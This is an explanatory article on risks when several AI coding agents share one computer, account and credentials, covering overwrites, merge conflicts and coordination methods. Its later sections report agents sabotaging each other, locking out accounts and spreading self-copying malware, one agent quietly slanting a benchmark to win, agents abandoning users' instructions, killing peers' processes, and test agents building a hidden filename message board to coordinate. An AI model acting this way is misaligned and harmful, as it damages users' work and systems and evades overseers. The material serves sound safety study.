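# Risks when several AI agents share one machine and its credentials

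## What do several agents share when they run on one machine?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an interface to another program. People now often run several agents side by side on one computer, under one user account, with the same passwords, keys and services. The agents can then overwrite each other's work, use up resources that another agent needs, combine permissions that the owner meant to keep separate, pass on an attacker's instructions, or cooperate on tasks they should do independently. Programs have shared computers since the 1960s, but the long-standing operating system rules for sharing mostly protect one person from another, and here all the agents belong to the same person.

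### Three agents on a laptop

Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop starts three coding agents in three terminal windows on one laptop, all working in the same folder. The login agent fixes a bug in the login page. The database agent moves the shop to a newer database library. The release agent runs the tests and publishes the new version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* reports that a growing number of engineers are experimenting with this way of working. One of them, Sid Bidasaria of the AI company Anthropic, had a few agents running throughout an interview about how the company built its coding agent, Claude Code.

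Each agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the program that passes the model inputs, runs its tool calls and applies its permission rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's loop into three steps: plan, act and observe. In the login agent's case, the model writes a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and passes back the output. If a test fails, the model responds with an edit, and the loop starts again. The model only produces text, so everything the agent does on the laptop goes through the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tools, sandboxes, memory and permission boundaries as parts of the harness.

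The developer could also start one agent, the orchestrator, and let it hand out parts of the task to other agents, called sub-agents. This changes little for the operating system, because the sub-agents' commands normally run under the same account as the orchestrator's. However, a dozen agents may now be running in one open window.

### How many agents people run at once

Most people still run only one or two agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 69% had a single agent in their workflow, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. Daily use was more common among people with specialised agents (85%) than among those with a single agent (54%).

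Jellyfish Research's undated *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses usage records rather than survey answers. Over 30 days, 84% of Claude Code users never ran more than two sessions at once, 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more. These peaks overstate how common concurrent use is, since only 6.1% of all active minutes involved more than one agent. However, the records cover one product and leave out sub-agents, so the true number of agents running was probably higher.

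The figures from inside AI companies are much higher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its own researchers use agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI published it on 18 November, and two thirds of its researchers ran four or more agents at once at times of peak use. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that more than a tenth ran at least 16 by mid-October. These figures are probably not comparable with the 4.7% from Jellyfish Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, OpenAI's previous figures, from September, included sub-agents as well as the agents that researchers launched themselves, and the November figures may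 well do the same.

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which said on 17 September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Soni reported the figure for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, and Ghaffary gave it as over 30,000 for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic also said that it screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions. The company counted its own agents, and none of these figures shows how many of them shared a machine or an account.

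### What the operating system checks

The core of an operating system, the kernel, controls access to files, memory and the network. It treats every running program as a process that carries the identity of a user account, normally that of the person who started it. Each file has an owner and a set of permissions that define what the owner, a named group of accounts, and everyone else may do with it. When a process asks to open a file, the kernel compares the process's account with the file's permissions and grants or refuses the request. Linux and macOS work this way, and Windows, which keeps more detailed lists of permissions, also bases access mainly on the account. The decision does not normally depend on which program makes the request or for what purpose.

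For example, the private key the developer uses to log in to the shop's server sits in a file that only the owner's account may read. This setting keeps out everyone else with an account on the laptop, but not the login agent, because its processes run under the owner's account.

Processes under the same account are similarly open to each other, and one can normally stop any other. Many secrets reach programs through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a process receives when it starts and usually passes on to any process it starts. If the developer's settings load a database password into every terminal window, all three agents have it. If the developer sets the password only in the release agent's window, the other two agents can still normally read it on Linux, because the system lets a process read the starting environment of other processes under the same account.

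Operating systems limit some of this sharing. Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, by default stops a process from reading the working memory of an unrelated one, and macOS asks the user before letting an application open certain folders. But macOS gives that permission to the whole application, so if all three agents run in the same terminal application, approving the request once gives all three access.

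Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program has it because of the account it runs under, and doesn't have to name or request it for each action. The release agent publishes a change with the command "git push", which specifies a server and a branch but no key. Git, the program that manages the versions of the code, finds the developer's stored credential (a password, key or token that proves to a service that the holder may act), and the server records the developer as the person who sent the change. The login agent could run the same command with the same result, though its task doesn't require it. Without ambient authority, a coding agent would take much longer to set up. But ambient authority can also lead to a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks that permission.

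Harnesses can add per-agent restrictions, which limit what one agent may read, write, run or contact. The developer might allow the login agent to edit only the login folder, and the harness can enforce that for its own editing tool. But if the same agent may also run the tests, they start as a new process under the developer's account. A line in a test file that rewrites the database settings will then take effect, because the kernel has no record of the harness's rule. The restriction holds for commands like this only if the harness also runs them in a sandbox, meaning any arrangement that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.

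### What else the agents have in common

The three agents also share the laptop's network access. If the developer has connected to the company's private network, each agent can reach it too, and a test database that accepts any connection from the laptop without a password will accept theirs. The agents use the same services, such as a code repository on the company's server and a source of downloaded packages. If a provider counts requests by key or by customer, its rate limit (a cap on requests per minute) applies to the three agents together, so a login agent stuck in a retry loop can leave the release agent waiting.

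Agents can also share stored memory, which is easier to overlook. Many harnesses save notes in files and load them at the start of a later session. The login agent can then read on Tuesday what the database agent wrote on Monday, whether or not it was true.

Much of this sharing is deliberate. Fu and colleagues describe repositories, tests and records of earlier runs as the common workspace through which agents coordinate and inspect each other's work, and they list keeping shared state consistent among the field's open problems. Blocking all sharing would also prevent the cooperation the developer wants.

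The agents often share a model as well, although it usually runs on a provider's computers and not on the laptop. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the failures of several instances can therefore correlate, because a feature of a shared workspace that leads one instance astray may do the same to the rest. Anderson bases this on a few incidents and concedes that nobody yet knows how strongly bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent. Still, it seems hard to dispute that when three copies of one model read the same misleading file, their readings are not independent.

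### Three degrees of sharing

Some groups of agents share less than the three on the laptop. The developer could put each agent in its own sandbox, typically a container or a virtual machine, but let them share a database and a package repository. Or the agents could run on separate machines and share only what they act on, such as a website or a public code repository.

| | One account | Separate sandboxes with common services | Separate machines that act on one target |
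|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the account can open | Only folders that the developer opens to several sandboxes | Only files held at the target |
| Running processes | Each agent can stop the others' | Normally separate | Separate |
| Credentials | All of the account's | Those that the developer copies into several sandboxes | Those that the developer copies to several machines |
| Network access | The same | Often one common route out | Usually separate |
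| Shared services | All | The common database, package repository and so on | The target itself |
| Rate limits | Common, if the provider counts by key or customer | The same | Common only with a common key or customer account |
| Stored memory | Common, if the agents load the same files | Separate, unless it sits in a common service | Separate, unless it sits at the target |

Incidents in 2026 show that the two looser arrangements can still cause problems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson, citing a talk by OpenAI's researchers, reports that the agents had built a hidden message board out of filenames in an internal package manager, the software they used to fetch code libraries. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but one shared service was enough to connect them. In tests by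 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site that hosts such repositories.

The degrees of sharing also differ in who can change the arrangement. On the laptop, the developer can change any part of it. This is a small case of what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent in the system. When agents meet on a public website, whoever runs the site controls part of the arrangement.

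### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way; in conflict, agents with different goals obstruct each other; and in collusion, agents cooperate where the people responsible for them did not want it. Outside attacks can trigger any of these failures, and the paper treats security separately, as one of several factors that raise the risk. Although a word like "collusion" suggests intent, Reid and colleagues use it for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming anything about what goes on inside the model, and that meaning is enough to describe the incidents.

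Miscoordination is the everyday risk for the online shop, since all three agents serve one developer. On one laptop the agents can clash at any moment, whereas agents on separate machines would mostly clash when they hand in finished work. For example, if the database agent restarts the test database while the release agent's tests are running, the tests fail and the release agent reports a nonexistent fault in the login page. The agents can also clash over the rate limit, which they share because they use the same credentials.

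Agents can come into conflict even when their goals are not far apart. Anderson recounts an experiment in which Anthropic put agents into one codebase with instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to malware that copied itself. A shared account gives agents much of what they need to do this, because each already has permission to stop the others' processes and delete their files. A shared credential gives them similar power on remote services, where one agent can delete the branch that holds another's work.

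To collude, the agents need a way to exchange information. They can use any place that one agent can write to and another can read, which includes nearly every folder when they run under one account. Shared credentials make the cooperation harder to notice afterwards. The server's log lists all three agents under the developer's name, so it may be impossible to tell from the log alone whether one agent carried out a series of actions or three agents each did part of it.

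A remedy for one failure can contribute to another. Training agents to serve as sub-agents should reduce miscoordination, but Anderson reports that OpenAI believes it played an important part in making them defer to other agents in the Hugging Face case. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company removed both. On the developer's laptop, a notes file in which each agent records what it is editing would prevent many clashes, but it would also give the agents a message board.

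## How do agents spoil each other's work on the same files, and what prevents it?

Agents that share a folder can accidentally damage each other's work, even when nobody attacks them and their goals agree. One agent may overwrite another's change, which is called a lost update. Two changes may merge cleanly but not work together, which is called a semantic conflict. An agent may also change a package, port or database while another is running tests.

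### How a change disappears

Suppose the login agent in the online shop has to shorten how long customers stay logged in, and the database agent has to enter the new database's address. Both values are in the same settings file.

1. At 10:00 the login agent reads the settings file, and at 10:01 the database agent reads it too. Both now hold the same version.
2. At 10:03 the login agent writes the file back with the logout time changed from 60 minutes to 15. Its tests pass, and it reports that the task is done.
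3. At 10:05 the database agent writes the file back with the new database address. It works from the copy it read at 10:01, so its version still has a logout time of 60 minutes.

The login agent's change is gone, and nobody gets an error message. The kernel allows both writes because both agents run under the developer's account. If the login agent didn't save its version in Git before 10:05, the repository has no record of the change. The developer still has a report that became false after two minutes.

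Some harnesses make this less likely with editing tools that replace one passage instead of the whole file, or that refuse an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. But like a harness's other rules, this check doesn't cover changes made from the command line, such as when a script regenerates a whole file.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The main agent had written and built a Rust program when one of its sub-agents replaced the main file and the build settings with a version that had a different layout. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two versions. The finished program passed the official test, so the overwrite caused only extra work, but that outcome depended on the main agent looking at the file again.

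### Changes that merge but do not work together

Git merges files as text, so if two agents change different lines of a file, it combines both changes whether or not the result makes sense. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, gives an example in which two agents edit the same file. The first renames the function "calc_fee" to "calc_service_fee" at the top. The second, whose copy still has the old name, adds a line near the bottom that calls "calc_fee". Git merges the edits without reporting a conflict, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists.

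A compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, reports this mistake at once. Other semantic conflicts are harder to find. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a structure that lets programs look up values by name. In a language such as Python, the error usually appears only when the program reaches the line that treats the list as a dictionary. A test that runs both halves together will catch it, but an agent that has only its own half of the task is unlikely to write that test.

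### An environment that changes during a test

Agents can also interfere with each other without touching each other's files. Suppose the release agent starts a six-minute test run at 11:00, and at 11:02 the database agent installs the new database library for the whole account. Every test that loads the library after 11:02 gets a version that the code under test doesn't support yet. If the release agent repeats the run, even more tests fail. This looks like a fault in the code, so the agent may try to fix code that was correct.

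Ports cause a similar problem. A port is a number that programs use to reach a server on a machine, and normally only one program can listen on a given port. If the login agent is running a test copy of the shop on port 8000, the database agent can't start its own copy there. This does little harm if the database agent reads the error message, but if it doesn't, its tests may connect to port 8000 anyway and check the login agent's version of the shop. If the agents share a test database, one may empty a table to get a clean start and delete a customer that another agent's test has just created.

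Li and colleagues also found cases of this. Two sub-agents of Claude Code each deleted and recreated the folder "/tmp/t1" for their own test data, and one carried on with the other's data without noticing. In another run, a sub-agent replaced the Git program, so later checks that called Git ran the replacement.

### How the risk grows with the number of agents

Suppose ten agents each edit 5 of a project's 200 files, and each picks its files at random. For two agents to avoid each other, all five of the second agent's files must come from the 195 that the first agent left alone. The chance of that is

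195/200 × 194/199 × 193/198 × 192/197 × 191/196 ≈ 0.88,

so two given agents overlap with a chance of about 12%. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 45 × 0.12 gives about 5 pairs that we should expect to overlap. The chance that no pair overlaps is only about 0.2%. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, twenty agents would form 190 pairs, of which about 23 would overlap.

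Overlap is more likely in practice because many tasks touch the same files, such as the settings, the list of required packages or the file that assigns web addresses to pages. If all the edits fell within the project's 50 busiest files, any two agents would have a 42% chance of overlapping, and the expected number of overlapping pairs would rise to 19.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, use a simpler formula for agents that each choose one file at the same moment. With two agents and five candidate files, the chance of a collision is 20%. They regard this as a lower bound, because agents given the same task and folder tend to make the same choice. With four agents, the same formula gives an 81% chance of a collision.

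An overlap isn't necessarily a loss, since two agents may edit a file an hour apart. But the calculation leaves out semantic conflicts between different files. The AgenticFlict dataset, cited in *ATM* (Huang, 2026), covers more than 107,000 simulated merges of changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. Of these merges, 27.67% had conflicts. The changes came from separate branches, so the figure measures how often they conflict when merged, not how often agents overwrite each other in one folder.

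### Sub-agents that share a task

Li and colleagues studied three products in which the main agent decides for itself when to start sub-agents. Claude Code used the model Claude Opus 5, Codex used GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code used Kimi K3. The researchers ran each product on 354 programming tasks twice, once with sub-agents and once without. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800. A hundred of the tasks involved repairing one fault in an existing project. The rest were much longer, such as rebuilding a whole command-line program from its documentation.

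Sub-agents didn't help with the short repairs. Claude Code solved 83% of them without sub-agents and 59% with them, Kimi Code 77% and 59%, and Codex 71% either way. On the longest tasks, Claude Code's success rate rose from 7% without sub-agents to 21% with them and Codex's from 21% to 25%, while Kimi Code's stayed at 25%. However, there were only 28 of these tasks, so Claude Code's gain amounts to four tasks. With sub-agents, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text providers charge for), and the average run took longer.

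The researchers read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents alongside the matching runs without them. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs with sub-agents. Of these failures, 213 involved agents writing to the same or related files at once, and 54 involved a contaminated environment, so the interference described above made up a third of the total. Its most common form, with 120 instances, was one agent overwriting a file that was meant to be handed in. Codex was especially prone to concurrent writes, which accounted for 63% of its failures.

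The other two thirds were mostly management failures, such as main agents starting more sub-agents than the time allowed or cutting them off before they had finished. Overwriting therefore explains only part of Claude Code's fall from 83% to 59%, and the study doesn't measure how much. Each task was also run only once in each mode, so small differences between the products may well be due to chance.

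### Agents that do not know of each other

An orchestrator can at least divide the work. Mediratta and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which two developers give separate tasks to their own agents and neither agent is told about the other. They built 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. In 85 pairs, the tasks make conflicting changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. In the other 70, the two pieces of code have to use the same interface, such as a function's name and the form of its result.

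The agents in the parallel arrangements worked in separate copies of the project. The researchers then combined the results in three ways: applying both sets of edits, running an ordinary Git merge, and using a model that specialises in resolving merge conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three combined versions passed the tests for both tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which they ran on 85 of the 155 pairs.

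| Arrangement | Success where the edits clash | Success where the halves need a common interface | Token cost relative to one agent (clash / interface) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| Two agents that know another exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 / 1.21 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 / 1.43 |
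| Two agents with messages and the text of each other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 / 1.31 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |

Six other combinations of harness and model showed the same drop. Their average score fell from 60% to 19% where the edits clashed and from 72% to 53% where the halves needed a common interface.

A lack of skill doesn't explain most of these failures. In 58% of Opus 4.8's failures on clashing edits, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. Nearly all of those cases produced a visible merge conflict. On the pairs that needed a common interface, 53% of the failures were semantic conflicts, in which the halves merged but the agents had chosen different names, function signatures or data formats.

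Messages helped little, which is somewhat surprising because the agents usually wrote about the right thing and reached a concrete agreement in more than half of the conversations. But they tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Agents that had the text of each other's task did much better, apparently because they divided up the work. On clashing pairs, 85% of their conversations assigned the disputed code to one agent, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18%.

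Working in turn recovered most of the loss with almost no extra tokens, because the second agent could see the first one's finished code. It takes longer, since the second agent has to wait. On clashing pairs, the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. Access to the edit history doubled overwriting from 15% to 30% of all hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

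Mediratta and colleagues chose these tasks because they require coordination, so the results show how badly agents handle clashes but not how often clashes happen in ordinary work.

### Worktrees and file ownership

Developers can prevent the overwriting at 10:05 by giving each agent a worktree, a second working copy of the repository with its own files and its own branch. The login agent and the database agent then each edit their own settings file. When they finish, Git compares both versions with the version they started from. It keeps both changes if they affect different lines, and stops with a conflict message if they affect the same lines. Creating a worktree takes little time or disk space. Zhao measured 125 milliseconds and 79 megabytes for a project of 1,000 files on a Mac.

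Separate folders protect agents' work only if the merge doesn't overwrite it. Cho and Lee had two agents build the same financial ledger in separate folders, then combined the folders by keeping the newer version of each file. The results averaged 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.544 of a single agent, because the second agent's main server file silently replaced the first one's during the merge. Git would have reported a conflict. A language model assigned the scores, and the averages come from 12 and 32 runs of one task.

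None of these studies compares Git worktrees with one shared folder, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, which used separate copies, suggests what problems worktrees leave unsolved. With an ordinary Git merge, the unaware agents succeeded on only 14% of the clashing pairs and 54% of those that needed a common interface. Nikolaev (2026) writes in *Claim Plane* that worktrees isolate bytes but do not establish that two planned changes are compatible.

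Often the orchestrator or the developer also assigns each file to one agent, which can work well when the parts of the job are independent. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, eight sub-agents handled packaging and checks while the main agent wrote the core of a text-extraction program, and the time fell from 734 to 468 seconds with all tests passed. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, agents that were given the text of each other's task succeeded in 61% of the runs where they assigned an owner to the disputed code and 29% of the runs where they didn't. Some of that gap may arise because owners are easier to assign when the pair of tasks is easier.

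Even when each file has one owner, agents can make incompatible assumptions about the interfaces between files. In another run that Li and colleagues describe, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while the sub-agent that owned the tests expected text such as "755". Neither had touched the other's files, but the first joint test run produced nine failures. Files that every task needs, such as the shop's settings, are also hard to assign because their owner becomes a bottleneck.

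### Claims made before writing

Agents often discover which files they have to change only while working, so several systems let an agent claim a file when it needs it.

In Cho and Lee's AgentRoom, the agents share one folder and call a tool to claim a file before writing to it. If another agent holds the file, the tool returns an error and the agent is supposed to choose different work. The claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file without claiming it. Cho and Lee chose this design because a strict lock would prevent one agent from correcting another's mistake. Agents made such corrections in two of the six runs they examined.

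On the ledger task, two agents in a shared folder with automatic merging scored 0.575 over 11 runs. Adding instructions to cooperate raised the score to 0.588 over 7 runs, and the full system with claims and messages reached 0.669 over 14. The second gain is larger, but with so few runs the researchers can't rule out chance. The full system also beat a single agent, which scored 0.544, but this doesn't show that claims prevent clashes, because lone agents were more likely to give up early. Across four tasks and three models, they did so in 31% of runs, typically after writing a single file, compared with 5% for pairs in AgentRoom. The benefit didn't extend to groups of three agents, which scored 0.553, or four, which scored 0.489.

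Claims seem to work better as tool calls than as messages. When two agents announced their claims in ordinary text on a harder task, one of two runs failed because both agents announced at the same moment and neither noticed the clash. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded.

Nikolaev's Claim Plane is stricter and requires each agent to declare in advance what it will certainly change, what it might change, and what it relies on. The system reserves the certain changes at once, and an agent whose changes overlap with them has to wait. It reserves the possible changes only when the agent first attempts one, and checks again for conflicts at that point. If an agent relied on something that another agent changes, the system marks the first agent's work as out of date. In the strict mode, a separate program called a broker writes to the files. Each new holder of write permission receives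 a higher number, and the broker rejects requests with a lower one, so an agent that stalls and resumes late can't overwrite its successor's work.

Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of tasks, with DeepSeek V4 Pro for planning and DeepSeek V4 Flash for coding. Unrestricted parallel work succeeded on two pairs. When the agents had to reserve every possible change at the start, all six pairs succeeded, but the system had made every pair work in turn. When agents could reserve the uncertain changes later, half of the pairs ran in parallel and three of the six succeeded. In a fourth arrangement, agents always worked in turn without reserving anything, and four pairs succeeded. The two arrangements in which every pair worked in turn differed by two successes, which suggests how much chance affects the results of such a small test. Nikolaev says the test is too small for comparisons.

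Huang's ATM divides files into smaller units, such as single functions, so that two agents can change different parts of one file. It also records a fingerprint of the file version each agent worked from and rejects the agent's write if the file has changed since. This check alone would have stopped the database agent at 10:05. Huang's main benchmark has 20 constructed scenarios, and he concludes that the approach is feasible but does not claim that it beats the alternatives.

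All of this works only if writes go through the claim system, which ordinary commands can bypass. Claim Plane can detect a violation afterwards by comparing the result with the claims, but it can't prevent one that bypasses the system.

### Merging edits as they happen

A system can merge agents' edits continuously instead of making them wait, much as online word processors do for people. The usual technique is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which gives every inserted character a permanent identity and a fixed rule for its position, so all copies of the text end up identical whatever order the edits arrive in. AgentRoom uses a CRDT underneath its claims, and the merge takes up to two seconds.

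A CRDT stops concurrent edits from erasing each other, but it doesn't check whether the merged text makes sense. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles. An agent may also base its next step on another agent's half-finished edit.

Pugachev's CodeCRDT (2025) relies on this kind of merging, and its agents coordinate by watching the shared document instead of making explicit claims. According to Cho and Lee, Pugachev found that it made some tasks 21% faster than sequential work and others 39% slower, and that 5–10% of the results had semantic conflicts. Cho and Lee found no semantic conflicts in their own main experiments and attribute this to explicit claims, but they used different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In their tests, a shared folder with merging alone scored slightly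 higher than a single agent, but the difference was much smaller than the normal variation between runs.

### Private copies committed as a transaction

Databases prevent a version of the lost-update problem with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Zhao's Aegis OS does the same for agents. When an agent starts, the system gives it a private copy of the project to edit and test in, and keeps a record of the original state. When the agent tries to commit, the system compares the original, the agent's version and the version now in the main folder for each changed file. It merges changes to different lines. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, it rejects the whole commit, leaves the main folder untouched and reports the conflicting lines to the agent.

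Before an agent's changes reach the main folder, the system can also merge other agents' changes into its private copy and run a check there, such as compiling the code. In the "calc_fee" example, the second agent's copy receives the new function name, the compiler reports an error at the call to the old one, and the commit fails. The agent can then correct the call and try again.

In Zhao's scripted test, three agents changed different functions in one file. When they wrote directly to a shared folder, only the last agent's change survived. With Aegis OS, all three changes survived and the merged program passed its tests. In ten more trials, where agents edited the same line, direct writing lost a change every time without warning, while Aegis OS caught every conflict. It also caught all ten semantic conflicts of the "calc_fee" kind.

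These results show that the mechanism works, but they give little evidence of how much it would help in practice. Zhao built the system and designed the tests, and writing directly from old copies is bound to lose all but the last version. Git worktrees would probably have preserved the three changes too, since Zhao's merge follows the same rules as Git's. The practical advantage over a worktree is that the check runs before the main folder changes. How many errors this catches depends on the check. A compiler finds a missing function, but it won't detect that one agent has started storing prices in cents while another still reads them as euros.

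The private copies are quick to make and take up little disk space. They are copy-on-write, so a file takes up new space only once an agent changes it. On a Mac, Aegis OS copied a project of 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds, and ten agents' copies together took up 19.5 megabytes instead of 781. On one common Linux file system, however, the ordinary copy command was faster than Aegis OS (9.9 against 15.6 milliseconds).

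### What a worktree leaves shared

A worktree is an ordinary folder, and the agents working in it still run under the developer's account. The login agent can therefore write to the database agent's worktree by using its full path, and every agent can still access the same processes and credentials. The agents also share the laptop's ports, so two of them can't both run a server on port 8000.

Worktrees can still share resources because of the files copied into them. If the repository's settings name port 8000 and a test database called "shop_test", every worktree starts with the same port and database. Git doesn't copy untracked files, which often include the file with the passwords, so the developer will probably copy that file into each worktree by hand, giving them all the same passwords. All worktrees of a repository also share the list where "git stash" stores unfinished changes, so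 one agent can fetch another's changes into its own folder by mistake.

A developer can prevent much of the accidental interference without a sandbox by giving each worktree its own port number, test database and installed packages. The extra databases and packages take up disk space and setup time, and this works only if every script uses the assigned values. A script with port 8000 or the path /tmp/t1 hard-coded will still collide.

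A sandbox around each agent's processes can remove that dependence on good scripts. On Linux, Aegis OS gives each agent's commands a sandbox with a private folder for temporary files and a separate set of ports, so two agents can both use "/tmp/t1" and port 8000 without conflict. The built-in sandbox on a Mac doesn't separate ports, so two agents using port 8000 there would still compete for it.

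## What do agents do when another agent stands in their way?

An agent often fails to notice when another agent accidentally overwrites its work. If the overwriting continues, the agent has to work out the cause and decide whether to repair the damage, ask a person for help, or act against whoever seems responsible. In tests by Anthropic, agents with incompatible instructions regularly sabotaged each other, sometimes with malware. Anthropic's agents have also stopped each other's programs in a case where nobody had planned a conflict.

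### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The language-conversion experiment that Anderson recounts comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic designed it after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). A fourth virtual machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. Each agent had to rewrite this backend in a different language, such as TypeScript, Rust or Go, and at first none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

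The agents shared only the fourth machine, where they had separate user accounts. The three agents on the online shop developer's laptop share much more. However, according to the transcripts, agents had administrator rights on the fourth machine, so they could stop any program on it and change the other agents' accounts.

A fight can start when each agent tries to keep its own version running. Suppose the Rust agent finishes its version and puts it into service. The TypeScript agent, which has just done the same with its own, finds the Rust version running instead and replaces it. To the Rust agent, something on the server now seems to be undoing a finished job, so it puts its version back and looks for a way to keep it there.

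All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing programs and stopped them. They locked the other agents' accounts or took away their administrator rights. Some planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work, and some of the malware copied itself. Agents also disguised their own programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

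### How the fights ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 had the highest share of truces, at 98% of runs, followed by Sonnet 5. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code checks, puts the share settled by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6, but these two figures don't appear in Anthropic's text.

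The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. If the server had been running a real shop, customers would have noticed the lockout even though it ended in a truce.

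The gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models is too large to be due to chance. But every run used the same scenario, in which three copies of one model had instructions that could not all be carried out, so the percentages don't show how often agents would fight in an ordinary project.

### Truces and a contest

The agents reached truces when they recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left each other notes in text files or in the messages saved with each version of the code. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had "behaved badly".

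In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to measure how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others. It also reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures to suit itself. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions.

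This was a better outcome than four hours of sabotage. The application presumably needed a single backend, so at least two of the agents had to give way. The contest gave them a reason to do so that all three accepted, and no agent had to lock the others out to enforce the result.

The choice of language belonged to the users. Someone who asks for TypeScript may have a team that knows only TypeScript, and that team is better off with a slower program it can maintain. A performance test can't show this. The agent that shaped the test also had an interest in the result. The agents could have avoided both problems by stopping, restoring the last working version and asking the users which language they wanted. That would have taken some time, but probably less than the fight did.

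Anthropic treats the contest as an example of a trade-off between autonomy and corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it. Training can make agents too willing to defer to each other, as OpenAI believes happened in the Hugging Face case. But Anderson warns that training them to resist exploitation may tie them more closely to their current goal and make them harder for people to redirect. Agents that handed the decision back to a person would avoid both problems. Anthropic says agents asked for human help in many of the successful runs, but doesn't give a number.

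### An accidental fight over mathematics problems

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a conflict that nobody had set up. A group of Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems with a shared working directory and shared rate limits, and many of them stopped other agents. Their tasks didn't conflict, since one agent's solution doesn't prevent another from finding its own.

Anthropic had already mentioned this kind of behaviour in June, in the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks (Anthropic, 2026). Its automated monitoring, which covers most internal use of the model, including test runs, detected rare cases of agents on the same machine killing each other's processes. Other kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, were more common but still appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

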